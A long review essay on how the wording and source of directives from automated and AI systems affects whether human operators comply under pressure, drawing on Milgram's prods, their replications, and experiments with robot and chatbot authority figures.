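# How the wording of AI directives affects whether human operators comply under pressure

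## What counts as compliance when a machine tells a person to act

Automated systems regularly send people messages that call for action. A collision-avoidance computer in an airliner tells the pilot to climb. Prescribing software in a hospital flags a dose as too high, a browser warns its user off a web page, and an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) asks for approval before it deletes a database. The person can obey, refuse or hesitate, and that choice may depend on the wording of the message, who or what seems to have sent it, and the pressure the person is under. Researchers try to determine how much each factor contributes.

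A directive is a message meant to get a person to do something, whether it is an order, a request or advice. The operator is the person who supervises a system and can stop it, take control of it or approve its actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes human oversight of AI as monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk, for instance by halting a process, overriding an output or escalating a decision.

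An AI system running a chemical plant might send three kinds of message to the one operator who watches over it. A shutdown message urges the operator to stop, or not to stop, a system or process: "Stop reactor 2." An override message is about whether to set aside the system's action and take control: "Automatic feed control is unreliable. Switch valve 12 to manual." An escalation message refers a decision to a person: "Proposed action: raise reactor 2 to 340 °C. Approve or reject." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) specifies that, to escalate, today's AI agents must pause before a consequential action, present structured information to a person, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

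Compliance is a little awkward to define when a system escalates a decision to an operator, because the operator can do what the message requests, which is to decide, and still answer no. When the system proposes an action and requests permission, it makes sense to count approval as compliance.

### Features of the wording

Suppose coolant flow to reactor 2 drops. The same event can produce quite different messages.

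| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Order or request | "Stop reactor 2." | "Could you stop reactor 2?" |
| Reason | "Stop reactor 2." | "Stop reactor 2, because coolant flow has halved." |
| Action or problem named | "Stop reactor 2." | "Reactor 2: coolant flow low." |
| Politeness | "Stop reactor 2." | "Sorry to interrupt. Please stop reactor 2." |
| Urgency | "Stop reactor 2." | "Stop reactor 2 immediately." |
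| Stated confidence | "Coolant leak. Stop reactor 2." | "Coolant leak, 70% likely. Stop reactor 2." |

A command message states the action to take, while a condition message states the problem and leaves the operator to choose the action. Aviation researchers call a condition message a status display. Experimenters have compared the two types directly, and the choice between them matters most when the operator has little time to work out the remedy.

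Grammar alone does not settle whether a sentence is an order or a request. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), which classifies the instructions people type to chatbots, separates imperatives from questions that also work as directives. "Could you stop reactor 2?" is such a question, and an operator who hears it from a shift supervisor has hardly more room to refuse than if it were an imperative. Polite wording may still reduce resistance, because people often resist messages that they feel threaten their freedom to choose. Psychologists call this response reactance, and the research that *Polite But Boring?* (2026) reviews mostly finds less of it when the speaker is indirect and polite.

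Real messages combine these features. "Sorry to interrupt, but coolant flow looks low, so could you stop reactor 2?" has an apology, a reason, a hedge and a question form that "Stop reactor 2" lacks. An experiment that compared only those two sentences could show that wording matters, but not which of these differences matters.

### The source and the pressure

Authority is the perceived right of a source to tell a person what to do. Status is the perceived rank of the source relative to that person, with or without a right to command. A shift supervisor has authority over the operator, while a visiting professor of chemical engineering has status but no right to give orders. A machine's authority usually comes from another source. For example, if site rules require the operator to stop the reactor whenever the safety system signals a stop, the message has the authority of those rules, however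 bluntly or gently it is phrased.

Pressure here means anything that makes checking a message difficult or risky, or refusing it uncomfortable. The simplest kind is a lack of time. In a drone-monitoring experiment in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four critical sensor readings, so a participant who stopped to double-check one spoken alert risked missing the next. A heavy workload can have the same effect without a deadline, because it leaves less attention for checking. Gaube and colleagues include time, mental effort and the consequences of delay among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible, and add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

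In the experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer when they were unsure. They declined somewhat more often when money was at stake, but AI advice made them decline far less often, with or without money at stake. This pattern largely held in a follow-up with 853 people who saw the advice automatically instead of asking for it, which is closer to the position of an operator who receives an unrequested message.

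*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) studied how pressure, including pressure from superiors, affects the choice of job interview questions from a bank of lawful and unlawful ones. Human resources professionals followed the law less well under pressure. The study mainly tested 18 language models, which were affected more by a company policy memo setting out mandatory areas to assess than by a memo from senior leadership telling them to look past the guidelines. This fits the idea that rules and rank influence compliance differently, but the memos also contained different requests, and results from models may not apply to people.

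### Compliance, overcompliance and reliance

Compliance means doing what a message says, whether or not the message is right. Overcompliance means doing it when the message is wrong and the person had grounds to refuse. An operator who has no independent gauge and no time to look at one therefore isn't overcomplying when a false alarm leads to a needless shutdown, and the fault lies with the alarm.

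*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a low-stakes case in which people talked with an AI that steered them towards particular choices. Those who got no help spotting the manipulation followed the AI's recommendation 71.7% of the time on average, and half of them picked a hotel that was rated lower and cost more than the alternative.

Refusal can be just as mistaken. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who were given a reason to worry about how they would look followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, even though they knew the advice was 85% accurate. When they rejected the advice, their own answers were right about a quarter of the time.

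Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance from reliance, which concerns what people do when the system is silent. A plant operator who stops the reactor at an alarm is complying, while one who skips the hourly gauge check because no alarm has sounded is relying. As *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out, both terms describe only behaviour and do not imply that the person trusts the system. People may follow an alarm they distrust because the rules require it. Better wording may change compliance with an alarm, but it cannot help an operator who relies on a system that misses a fault, because that operator receives no message.

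### Why a high compliance rate is not the goal

In a hypothetical example, a system sends 100 shutdown messages, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. The designers try two wordings, and operators respond as follows.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Right messages followed (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Right messages refused | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong messages followed (of 20) | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong messages refused | 2 | 14 |
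| Compliance | 94% | 74% |
| Correct responses | 78 | 82 |
| Cost, if a missed shutdown costs 10 and a needless one 1 | 58 | 126 |

Wording A gets more compliance, but operators who read wording B do the right thing more often, 82 times compared with 78. Wording A is still better because its errors are less serious. It leads to 4 missed shutdowns and 18 needless ones, while wording B leads to 12 missed and 6 needless. If a missed shutdown counts as 10 times as bad as a needless one, the total harm is 4 × 10 + 18 = 58 for wording A and 12 × 10 + 6 = 126 for wording B. Wording A remains better as long as a missed shutdown is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless one.

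Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, explains how this can happen. It splits performance into sensitivity, which is how well a person tells right messages from wrong ones, and response bias, which is their general readiness to say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same two quantities to people who check AI outputs for errors and unfairness.

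Operators who read wording A follow 95% of the right messages and 90% of the wrong ones. They comply very readily, and whether the message is right makes almost no difference. With wording B the figures are 85% and 30%, so operators are much better at telling right messages from wrong ones and much less ready to comply. Sensitivity is usually calculated as d′ = z(right followed) − z(wrong followed), where z converts a percentage to a distance on a normal curve. This gives about 0.36 for A and 1.56 for B. Bias is usually calculated as minus half the sum of the same two z values, which gives about −1.46 for A and −0.26 for B. A lower number means operators are more ready to comply.

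Wording A has the lower cost in this example because it makes operators more likely to comply. Compliance is favored so heavily here that an operator who obeyed all 100 messages without reading them would do better still, at a cost of 20. If only 20 of the 100 messages were right and operators complied at the same rates, A would cost 82, B would cost 54, and obeying every message would cost 80. We can't judge a wording without knowing how often the system is right and what each kind of error costs.

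Designers who fear misses tend to set alarm thresholds low, an approach that *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls fail-safe. Software that looks for underwater mines works this way, as Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. The approach makes sense for a single alarm. In dispensing pills, the example in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a false alarm is a minor disruption, but a miss may send out the wrong drug. Over many alarms, though, a low threshold produces many false ones, and operators become slower and less willing to respond, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. In other cases, complying wrongly is the worse mistake, such as when an AI agent seeks permission to delete a database and the operator approves it in error.

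The same theory gives a finer measure than counting who obeyed. An operator normally has some evidence of their own, such as a gauge or a camera, and acts only when that evidence passes a cutoff. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes compliance as how far the cutoff shifts when an alarm sounds, and compares that shift with the best one given the alarm's quality. Too large a shift is overcompliance, and too small a shift means the operator is making too little use of good advice.

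### The shortage of direct tests

Few experiments vary the wording of a message from a modern AI system and record whether a person under pressure obeys it. Fewer still use shutdown, override or escalation messages. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds "significant empirical gaps" in research on human oversight generally, and reports that most of this research is conceptual or limited to artificial checking tasks.

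Studies often have a suitable setting or a suitable comparison, but not both. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) placed four groups of 23 people in a simulated control room modelled on a formaldehyde plant, which is very close to the right setting, but it varied the support each group had (one had an AI aid) rather than the phrasing of a directive. Other studies vary the phrasing but test AI models instead of people. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that one AI coding agent followed direct instructions 78.0% of the time and conditional ones 64.2%, while adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested "must", "should" and "recommend" on several models. The wording made no difference to some, while others stopped complying once it fell short of an order. The same comparisons would be worth making with human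 operators, but these results are about language models.

Das and colleagues' drone experiment comes closest to a direct test here. In it, 114 participants listened to one of two spoken assistants. One described every problem in full ("drone 3, battery low"), in the order they arose. The other shortened the alert ("battery low") when the listener had reason to know which drone it concerned, and used the time saved to report problems the listener did not expect. People with the second assistant caught 85.8% of critical problems, compared with 78.5% for the first. According to a signal detection analysis, the improvement came from better discernment, with no reliable change in readiness to click.

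That is a real gain under time pressure, but it does not settle much about obedience. The second assistant differed in which problems it announced and when, as well as in how it phrased them, so the researchers say they cannot attribute the gain to phrasing alone. Both assistants were also always truthful, so participants never had to refuse a wrong alert and the experiment could not test overcompliance.

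Most of the evidence therefore has to come from related cases, each of which resembles a different part of the operator's situation. Milgram's obedience experiments combined scripted orders with strong pressure, but a person gave the orders. Cockpit systems issue commands that pilots must act on within seconds, using a small, fixed vocabulary that the pilots have been trained on. Experiments with robots examine whether a machine can have authority at all, and how people respond when a robot objects to being switched off. Browser and clinical warnings show how people's responses to a message change after they have seen it many times. The designers of an AI system that composes its own messages, unlike those of a cockpit computer, can't test every sentence before an operator has to act on it.

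## Milgram's four prods and which of them worked

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public at Yale University for what he told them was a study of memory. Each participant played a "teacher", who read out word pairs and tested whether a "learner", usually in the next room, remembered them. For every wrong answer the teacher had to give the learner an electric shock, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor, who in most versions protested and then screamed. In the baseline version 65% of teachers went to 450 volts, as Haslam and Reicher recount in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012).

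When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter replied with a scripted sentence, or prod, and moved to the next one only if the teacher still held back. The first prod was "Please continue" or "Please go on", the second was "The experiment requires that you continue", the third was "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and the fourth was "You have no other choice, you must go on." He also had two other scripted replies, one for teachers who worried about injuring the learner and one for teachers who said the learner wanted to stop.

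The prods are useful here because their wording went from a polite request to a flat order while the speaker and the act he wanted stayed the same.

### What people did after each prod

In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a replication that stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first calls out in distress. His team later found that 64% of participants who heard "Please continue" went on, compared with 46% for "The experiment requires that you continue" and 10% for "It is absolutely essential that you continue". Nobody went on after "You have no other choice", the only one of the four that is clearly an order. Jarrett (2011), in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies*, quotes the team's conclusion that the more a prod resembled an order, the less likely people were to comply.

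Milgram's own recordings support this. *Obedience without orders* (Gibson, 2019) reports that in two of his conditions the experimenter used "You have no other choice" on 23 people, and only two of them gave any further shocks. One participant in the Yale archive answered this prod with "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America".

The experimenter always used the prods in the same sequence, so the order reached only people who had already resisted the other three. Its failure therefore doesn't show that people resist orders and give in to polite requests. Suppose 100 reluctant teachers go through the sequence once, at Burger's rates. After "Please continue", 64 of them carry on. The other 36 hear that the experiment requires it, and about 17 of those carry on. Two more do so after "absolutely essential". The order is then tried on the 17 most stubborn of the original 100, who might have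 refused however the experimenter had phrased it.

The same problem affects a later count by David Kaposi, a psychologist who went through the tapes of 140 of Milgram's sessions. In The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, he reports that the experimenter used "Please continue" nearly three times as often as the other prods combined, and that it almost always worked. When the experimenter argued instead, teachers tended to quit at once. One woman, unnerved when the learner fell silent at 405 volts, asked whether he was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and she moved on to 420. Kaposi thinks the phrase was powerful because it dismissed such worries. He may be right, but the experimenter used it on people who had merely paused or asked a question, and presumably kept his arguments for people who were already objecting.

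### One prod per person

In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014) gave each participant only one of the four prods, to separate the effect of a prod's wording from the effect of its place in the sequence. They recruited 100 volunteers for an online study, supposedly about the neuroscience of word and image associations, and assigned 25 to each prod. Participants had to describe 30 pictures of groups of people, choosing one of five negative words, such as "deceitful" or "lazy", for each. The first picture showed the Ku Klux Klan, so choosing a negative word was easy. The groups then became steadily more pleasant, ending with a family walking in a park. After every picture, the screen displayed the prod above two buttons, one to continue and one to stop.

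Beforehand, 25 other people judged what kind of statement each prod was. The table shows their judgments next to the results. The last column is calculated from the previous two and counts everyone who finished as having stopped at picture 30.

| Prod | How judges classified it | Mean stopping point | Finished all 30 | Mean stopping point of those who quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | Request (88%) | 21.7 | 24% | about 19 |
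| "The experiment requires that you continue" | Reference to science (44%) | 26.9 | 64% | about 21 |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | Order (36%) or reference to science (32%) | 23.0 | 56% | about 14 |
| "You have no other choice, you must go on" | Order (76%) | 19.5 | 44% | about 11 |

Participants who saw "The experiment requires that you continue" went furthest and were the most likely to finish. They went reliably further than those who saw "Please continue" or the order, and were reliably more likely to finish than those who saw "Please continue". This is decent evidence that giving a reason works better than a bare request, at least when the task is unpleasant and the person can leave with one click.

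The evidence on orders is much weaker. Haslam and colleagues conclude that "people do not naturally obey orders", and others have taken the prods as proof that orders cause disobedience. Yet 44% of the people who saw the order finished, compared with 24% of those who saw "Please continue". That gap, 11 people against 6, is too small to show that the order worked better, and the researchers do not report it as reliable, but it certainly does not show that the order worked worse. Across all four conditions, the correlation between how much a prod sounded like an order and whether people finished was 0.05, which is practically zero. The order did worse only on the average stopping point and on whether people filled in the closing questionnaire, and on both the reliable difference was with "The experiment requires that you continue".

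The last column of the table may explain why the two measures disagree. People who quit after the order stopped at about picture 11 on average, which showed American soldiers, while people who quit after "Please continue" lasted until about picture 19, which showed fast-food workers. So the order may have driven some people away while the task was still fairly easy, perhaps because the tone annoyed them. These averages come from only 14 and 19 people, so they are weak evidence at most. The set-up also made the order seem stranger than it was in Milgram's laboratory, where the experimenter gave an order only to someone who was refusing. Here the screen told people they had no choice just after they had willingly insulted the Ku Klux Klan, and the message appeared directly above a button marked "Click to Stop".

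Unlike Milgram's experiment, this one resembles an operator's situation in that the prod was text on a screen, with no experimenter in the room. But it had no victim who objected and no time pressure.

### Engaged followership

Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and hand over responsibility for the outcome. Haslam and Reicher reject this and propose an account they call engaged followership, in which participants kept going because they identified with the scientific project and believed it was worth the discomfort. Participants were torn between the experimenter and the learner, and those who identified more with the experimenter's cause went further. On this view, "The experiment requires that you continue" works because it appeals to a goal the participant shares, while an order backfires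 because it makes the experimenter an outsider acting against the participant.

The 2014 results fit this account, but they don't establish it. The judges' ratings of how far each prod referred to science and how far it offered a justification were perfectly correlated across the four prods, so the results don't show whether people responded to science in particular or would have continued for any reason that sounded sensible. The difference matters to anyone who writes messages to operators, because a message like "Stop reactor 2, because coolant flow has halved" gives a reason without asking the operator to identify with a mission.

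Later tests of the account have given mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, told some participants they were helping neuroscience and others they were helping social science, on the theory that neuroscience seems more like proper science. The neuroscience group did more of an unpleasant task in two studies, but the difference did not appear in a third.

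Milgram's participants seldom explained themselves in these terms either. The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz examined 91 interviews held straight after the sessions. Fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment, The Psychologist reports, and only six of the 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific". Many more of the obedient participants, 33 of 46, explained at least once that the learner wasn't really being harmed, according to an article from Hachette Learning. Gibson warns against taking these interviews at face value, because people who have just gone up to 450 volts have a strong reason to look for an excuse.

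Participants' behavior during the sessions is harder to dismiss. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to complete five steps, from reading the question to announcing the correct answer. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Kaposi and his colleague David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings against this procedure. Obedient participants broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. Participants who eventually quit broke it in 30.6% of theirs before stopping. If commitment to the memory study had kept people going, the most obedient participants should have followed its procedure most carefully. The researchers accept that stress could also explain the violations, since obedient participants heard far more screaming.

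A Polish experiment tested the importance of science more directly. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Milgram's procedure inside and outside a university, and presented it as either science or marketing research. Neither the place nor the purpose made a significant difference to obedience, which was about as high as in the 1960s. Engaged followership predicts fewer shocks when the purpose is marketing. The result calls for some caution, because so many people obey in these shortened versions that the rate has little room to rise. In another recent Polish experiment, reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found that 36 of 40 people in the standard role went up to 150 volts. Still, a purpose that people cared about much less should have been able to lower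 the rate.

### A demand compared with a free choice

*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) compared an instruction with a reminder that the person is free to refuse, which none of the prods experiments did. An experimenter told participants that he was studying what destruction feels like, and asked them to grind up coffee beans and then live beetles in a converted coffee grinder. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe, but participants didn't know this until afterwards.

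In the demand condition the experimenter gave the instruction. If a participant objected he said "Follow my instructions. I am responsible", and after a second objection he said the purpose of the experiment made it necessary to proceed. In the other condition he said nearly the same things but added each time that the decision was the participant's own. In the first experiment 22 of 23 people in the demand condition ground up the beetles, or believed they did, compared with 7 of the 22 who were reminded that the decision was theirs. In the second experiment the figures were 22 of 31 and 11 of 30. The gap was large both times, though it shrank from 64 percentage points to 34.

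People do comply with demands, and telling them that they may refuse makes many of them refuse. This contradicts the 2014 results less directly than it may seem to. The experimenter in the demand condition never said that participants had no choice, and most of them needed no prod. In the first experiment, 19 of the 23 went ahead on the opening instruction. The experiments compared an ordinary instruction with one that explicitly allowed refusal, and neither is much like "You have no other choice".

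The appeal to science persuaded few people in the first experiment's free-choice condition. There, 17 people objected often enough to hear both prods, including the one about the purpose of the study. Only 7 people complied in total, and 5 of them had needed no prod, so at most 2 of those 17 changed their minds. However, that prod also ended with another reminder that they could refuse, which made it a weaker appeal than "The experiment requires that you continue". Götz and colleagues suspect that their obedient participants felt obliged to the experimenter because they had agreed to do something together, and that few were persuaded by his goal.

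Any message to an operator either assigns responsibility or leaves it open, and both lines of research have findings about responsibility. Jarrett notes that in Burger's replication, participants who said they felt responsible for their actions were the least likely to go on. Yet the people who went through with killing the beetles in the second experiment felt highly responsible, although the experimenter was ready to tell anyone who objected that the responsibility was his. People can evidently comply even if such an assurance does not relieve them of their sense of responsibility.

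Designers of automated systems might add a sentence such as "You remain in control" or "The final decision is yours" to a shutdown message, out of politeness or for legal reasons. If the effect carries over to these systems, the added sentence would lower compliance with both right and wrong messages. It is unknown whether it would lower both equally, because obeying was never the correct response in the beetle experiments.

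### Obedience without an order

Gibson accepts that direct orders did little to make Milgram's participants continue, but he thinks psychologists were wrong to conclude that the experiments were not about obedience. His example is a man in a version where the teacher had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate to deliver the shock. The learner repeatedly said he wanted to stop. The experimenter told the man to push the hand down and said "Please continue", and the man asked only a question about procedure. He went on to 450 volts without objecting, so the experimenter never needed a stronger prod. Gibson argues that the man was obeying the whole arrangement, including the laboratory, its rules and a person obviously in charge. The prods were a last resort for when this arrangement failed to keep someone going.

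On this view, "Please continue" is worded as a request but had the force of an order because it came from the person running the laboratory. An experiment that varies only the wording will therefore miss much of what makes people comply. Researchers have also let robots run versions of the procedure to study how much of the experimenter's authority a machine could have.

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment, and obedience differed widely between them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going on to 450 volts. (This is Nick Haslam, not Alexander Haslam, who co-authored the engaged followership account.) Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to the end. To gauge how much the situation mattered, the researchers coded each version on 14 features and used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of obedience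 while holding the others fixed.

The strongest effect came from directiveness, which is whether the experimenter told the teacher to raise the shocks or left the level open. When he left it open, 12 of 100 people went to 450 volts, compared with 49% of the rest. In the regression, leaving it open cut the odds of full obedience by a factor of about 16. This is consistent with the failure of "You have no other choice", because directiveness here means saying clearly what to do, not saying it harshly. People rarely took the extreme action unless the experimenter asked for it, and once he had asked, more forceful wording did little to persuade those who resisted.

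The result for legitimacy was odder. In two versions the experimenter left, and another apparent volunteer took over and proposed the shock levels. In the raw figures, 38% obeyed this peer, not reliably different from 44% elsewhere, but in the regression the odds of obedience were higher under the peer than under a scientist. Nick Haslam and colleagues suspect that this is an artefact of overlapping features, and their tables show how it could arise. The experimenter was absent from both peer versions, so the regression in effect compares them with the two other versions in which he was absent, where only 24 of 80 people obeyed. The 11 of 20 who obeyed the peer in one version is high by comparison. These are too few people to conclude safely that rank is irrelevant, or that higher rank reduces obedience.

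The setting had no reliable effect either. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people (47.5%) went to 450 volts, compared with over 60% at Yale. That drop is not unusual given the variation among all 21 versions, though textbooks often present it as proof that prestige matters. The Polish result on location is also consistent with no reliable effect.

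### When the instruction is to stop

Almost everything above concerns people pressed to continue something they found objectionable. An operator who receives a shutdown message is usually being asked to do something protective, and so will probably feel that complying is right.

The synthesis left out two versions in which obeying meant stopping short of 450 volts. In one, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner urged him to carry on. In the other, the experimenter and the learner swapped roles. All 40 participants in these versions obeyed. Similarly, only 4 of 20 people went to the end when two experimenters disagreed in front of the teacher, one saying to stop and the other to continue.

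Because everybody obeyed, different wording could not have raised compliance. An operator's choice is harder. Milgram's teachers lost almost nothing by stopping, while an operator who shuts down a reactor needlessly loses production and may have to explain the decision to a manager. Stopping was also always the right thing to do in Milgram's laboratory, so his experiments cannot show whether people would obey a mistaken instruction to stop. They are more similar to cases where a message urges an operator to keep a process running despite a worrying gauge reading, or to approve an action that looks dangerous, because the operator, like the teachers, has to resist the message to prevent harm.

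## Robots, chatbots and people as the source of an order

Milgram's experimenter was visibly in charge of a university laboratory, whereas operators get many of their instructions from a machine. Since 2013, researchers have put robots, and more recently a chatbot, in the experimenter's place to test whether people are less likely to obey the same words when they come from a machine. People obeyed the machine far less than the human in several of these experiments, but obeyed both equally in others.

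### Dull work under a robot's supervision

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, replaced Milgram's shocks with a tedious task. Participants changed file extensions by hand from "jpg" to "png", starting with 10 files and going on to batches of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. Nobody told them how many batches there were. If they showed reluctance, the experimenter urged them on with prods modelled on Milgram's. The session stopped after 80 minutes, and the researchers counted participants as obedient if they were still working then.

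Half of the participants took instructions from a human experimenter in a lab coat. The other half took them from a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice, which the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), the researchers' own account, reports that 86% of participants obeyed the human to the end and 46% obeyed the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and many then carried on working, although the researchers had expected them to more or less ignore it.

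The same group later tested other machines. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), 38% of participants obeyed a disc-shaped robot with no human features, and 50% obeyed a computer server fitted with lights and sounds. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether it seemed to act on its own or under remote control. These comparisons are weak. One of the group's experiments had only 32 participants, of whom 44% obeyed, so the 12-point difference between the disc and the server could reflect the choices of one or two people. The paper also reports that 86% obeyed the human and 46% obeyed the Nao, the same figures as in 2013. These are presumably the same participants, in which case the gap between human and machine depends on a single group who had a human experimenter.

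Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter comparison in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*. Participants searched grainy radar images for hostile vehicles while a coach announced how many they had found. They could practise until they felt ready for a test, though no test existed. The first four times they asked to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising, starting with "Please continue with practice" and eventually calling further practice "absolutely essential". The fifth request ended the session.

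The coach was a person, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner with a printed shell and a camera). A second experiment, with Air Force cadets, added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The human coach followed the robots' script and, like them, ignored any question that the script did not cover, so the wording was the same. The table gives the average time from a participant's first request to the fifth.

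| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter | not used | 7.8 minutes |

The human coaches kept people at the task between two and three and a half times as long as the robots did. Neither a more human shape nor Baxter's size made a reliable difference. The cadets, whose training stresses obedience to a chain of command, stayed at the task for the robots about as long as the civilians did. Part of the cadet data had already appeared in a 2019 paper, so the two publications aren't independent confirmations. People who stayed on for a robot found targets just as accurately as those who stayed on for a human.

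Participants complied more with the human coaches, but it is less clear that this was the better response. After every 25 images, the screen showed a score that the researchers had made up, slightly above the pass mark. This gave participants some reason to think they were ready, even though the coach told them otherwise. Those who dismissed the robot sooner may have weighed the score sensibly. Since there was no test, the experiment can't show whether the extra practice was worthwhile or overcompliance.

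A Polish team found a much smaller gap when it returned to file renaming. In Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, 75% of participants obeyed a human and 63% obeyed a humanoid robot. The robot's figure is described as "notably lower" in the abstract, but as slightly lower by Maj in an account from SWPS University. A 12-point difference is hard to establish, because an experiment would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance.

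The SWPS account also reports that people renamed an average of 355 files under the human, at 23 seconds each, and 224 under the robot, at 82 seconds each. The file counts and times cannot both describe a typical worker, because 355 files at 23 seconds each would take over two hours and 224 files at 82 seconds each would take over five. Perhaps a few people who barely worked raised the average time per file. The file counts are easier to interpret, and they suggest that people worked less hard for the robot as well as obeying it less.

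### Shocks and coins

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), participants told to give electric shocks to someone in the next room obeyed a robot as often as a professor. The study used the shortened procedure, which ends at the tenth button, or 150 volts. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at button 8.

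So a robot can get people to do something they believe is hurting a stranger, but the study was too small to show that the robot had as much authority as the professor. With 20 people in each group and 90% obedience, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or about 9.5 percentage points, which gives a margin of roughly 19 points either way. The study could easily have missed a gap as large as the 12 points in the file-renaming experiment.

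A much larger experiment found the same thing with a rule shown on a screen. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants did what the researchers call the coins task.

1. The screen shows 20 coins, each worth 10 cents, and a minus sign.
2. One coin disappears every second. The participant can press a "Stop" button at any time and keep whatever is left.
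3. The instructions state a rule, which is to press the button only after the minus sign has changed to a plus.
4. The sign changes after 12 seconds. Participants know that it will change but not when.

Someone who ignores the rule and stops at once keeps $2.00, while someone who follows it keeps at most $0.80, so obedience costs $1.20. The real stakes were lower because the researchers paid out on only one of the study's four parts, drawn at random. If each part was equally likely, following the rule cost about 30 cents on average. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and brought no punishment, and participants had to answer questions to show that they understood the payoffs.

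Half of the participants read "The rule was chosen by the artificial intelligence ChatGPT", and the other half read that another Prolific user in the United States had chosen it. All participants had to identify the source correctly before they could start. Both statements had some basis in fact, because in an earlier pilot 28.2% of 291 Prolific users had said they would impose the rule, and a ChatGPT model chose to impose it in 45 of 100 separate chats.

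People complied with the rule attributed to ChatGPT 64.3% of the time and with the rule attributed to a person 63.9% of the time. Suri and colleagues had predicted higher compliance for the person. They also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any difference large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 6.7 percentage points, based on how far an experimenter's influence might shift behaviour in their earlier work, and the whole range of plausible differences was smaller than that. This result is much stronger evidence of no meaningful difference than the shock experiment, which did not find a difference but did not rule one out.

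The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The human in this experiment was an anonymous stranger with no right to give orders, so ChatGPT only had to match a person without authority. Both sources gave only the rule, and neither could respond to a refusal. An operator who receives a one-line message from an AI system is in a similar position, but usually has better reasons both to obey and to refuse than these participants had.

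### Felt closeness and the opinion of other people

Suri and colleagues also measured how close participants felt to whoever had set the rule. Participants slid two circles together, one for themselves and one for the rule-setter, and the overlap gave a score from 1 to 11. The average score was 5.7 for a fellow Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT.

This closeness did not reliably predict whether people followed the rule when the coins were disappearing. Among participants given ChatGPT's rule, 66.8% of the half who felt closer to ChatGPT complied, compared with 61.7% of the half who felt more distant, a difference that could be due to chance. Closeness did predict answers to a second set of questions, which asked participants what they would do if a given share of other people disapproved of breaking the rule, or followed it. Each extra point of closeness went with about two percentage points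 more compliance in these answers. For example, if 41 to 60% of others disapproved, 69.7% of those who felt close to ChatGPT said they would follow its rule, compared with 51.4% of those who felt distant.

The researchers did not manipulate closeness, and they measured it only after participants had made their choices, so this result does not show that a chatbot can gain obedience by seeming closer to its user. Participants who felt closer to the rule setter, whether human or machine, were also more inclined to say that people in general should follow rules like this one, which may mean that they were simply more accommodating.

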